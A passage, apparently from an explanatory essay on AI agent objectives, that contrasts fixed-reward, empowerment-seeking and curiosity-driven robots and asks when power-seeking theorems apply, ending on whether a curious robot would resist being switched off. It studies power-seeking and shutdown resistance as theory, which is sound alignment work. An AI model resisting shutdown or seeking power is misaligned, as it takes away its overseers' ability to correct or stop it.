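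The type does let us predict how an agent's ranking would respond to a change in the world. If the vending machine runs out of stock, the empowerment robot no longer has a reason to keep the token. A robot with a fixed reward for holding the token should still keep it, just as the robot with the copied table kept going to cell 3 after someone built the wall.

The type also determines which general results apply. The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* are about fixed rewards on states. They don't directly cover a robot that tries to spread its visits evenly, because no fixed reward represents its objective. They could cover information gain if we counted beliefs as part of the state, but they describe what most rewards favour, which may not be what information gain favours. To predict whether a particular curious robot would resist being switched off, we would have to work out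 what it had left to learn.
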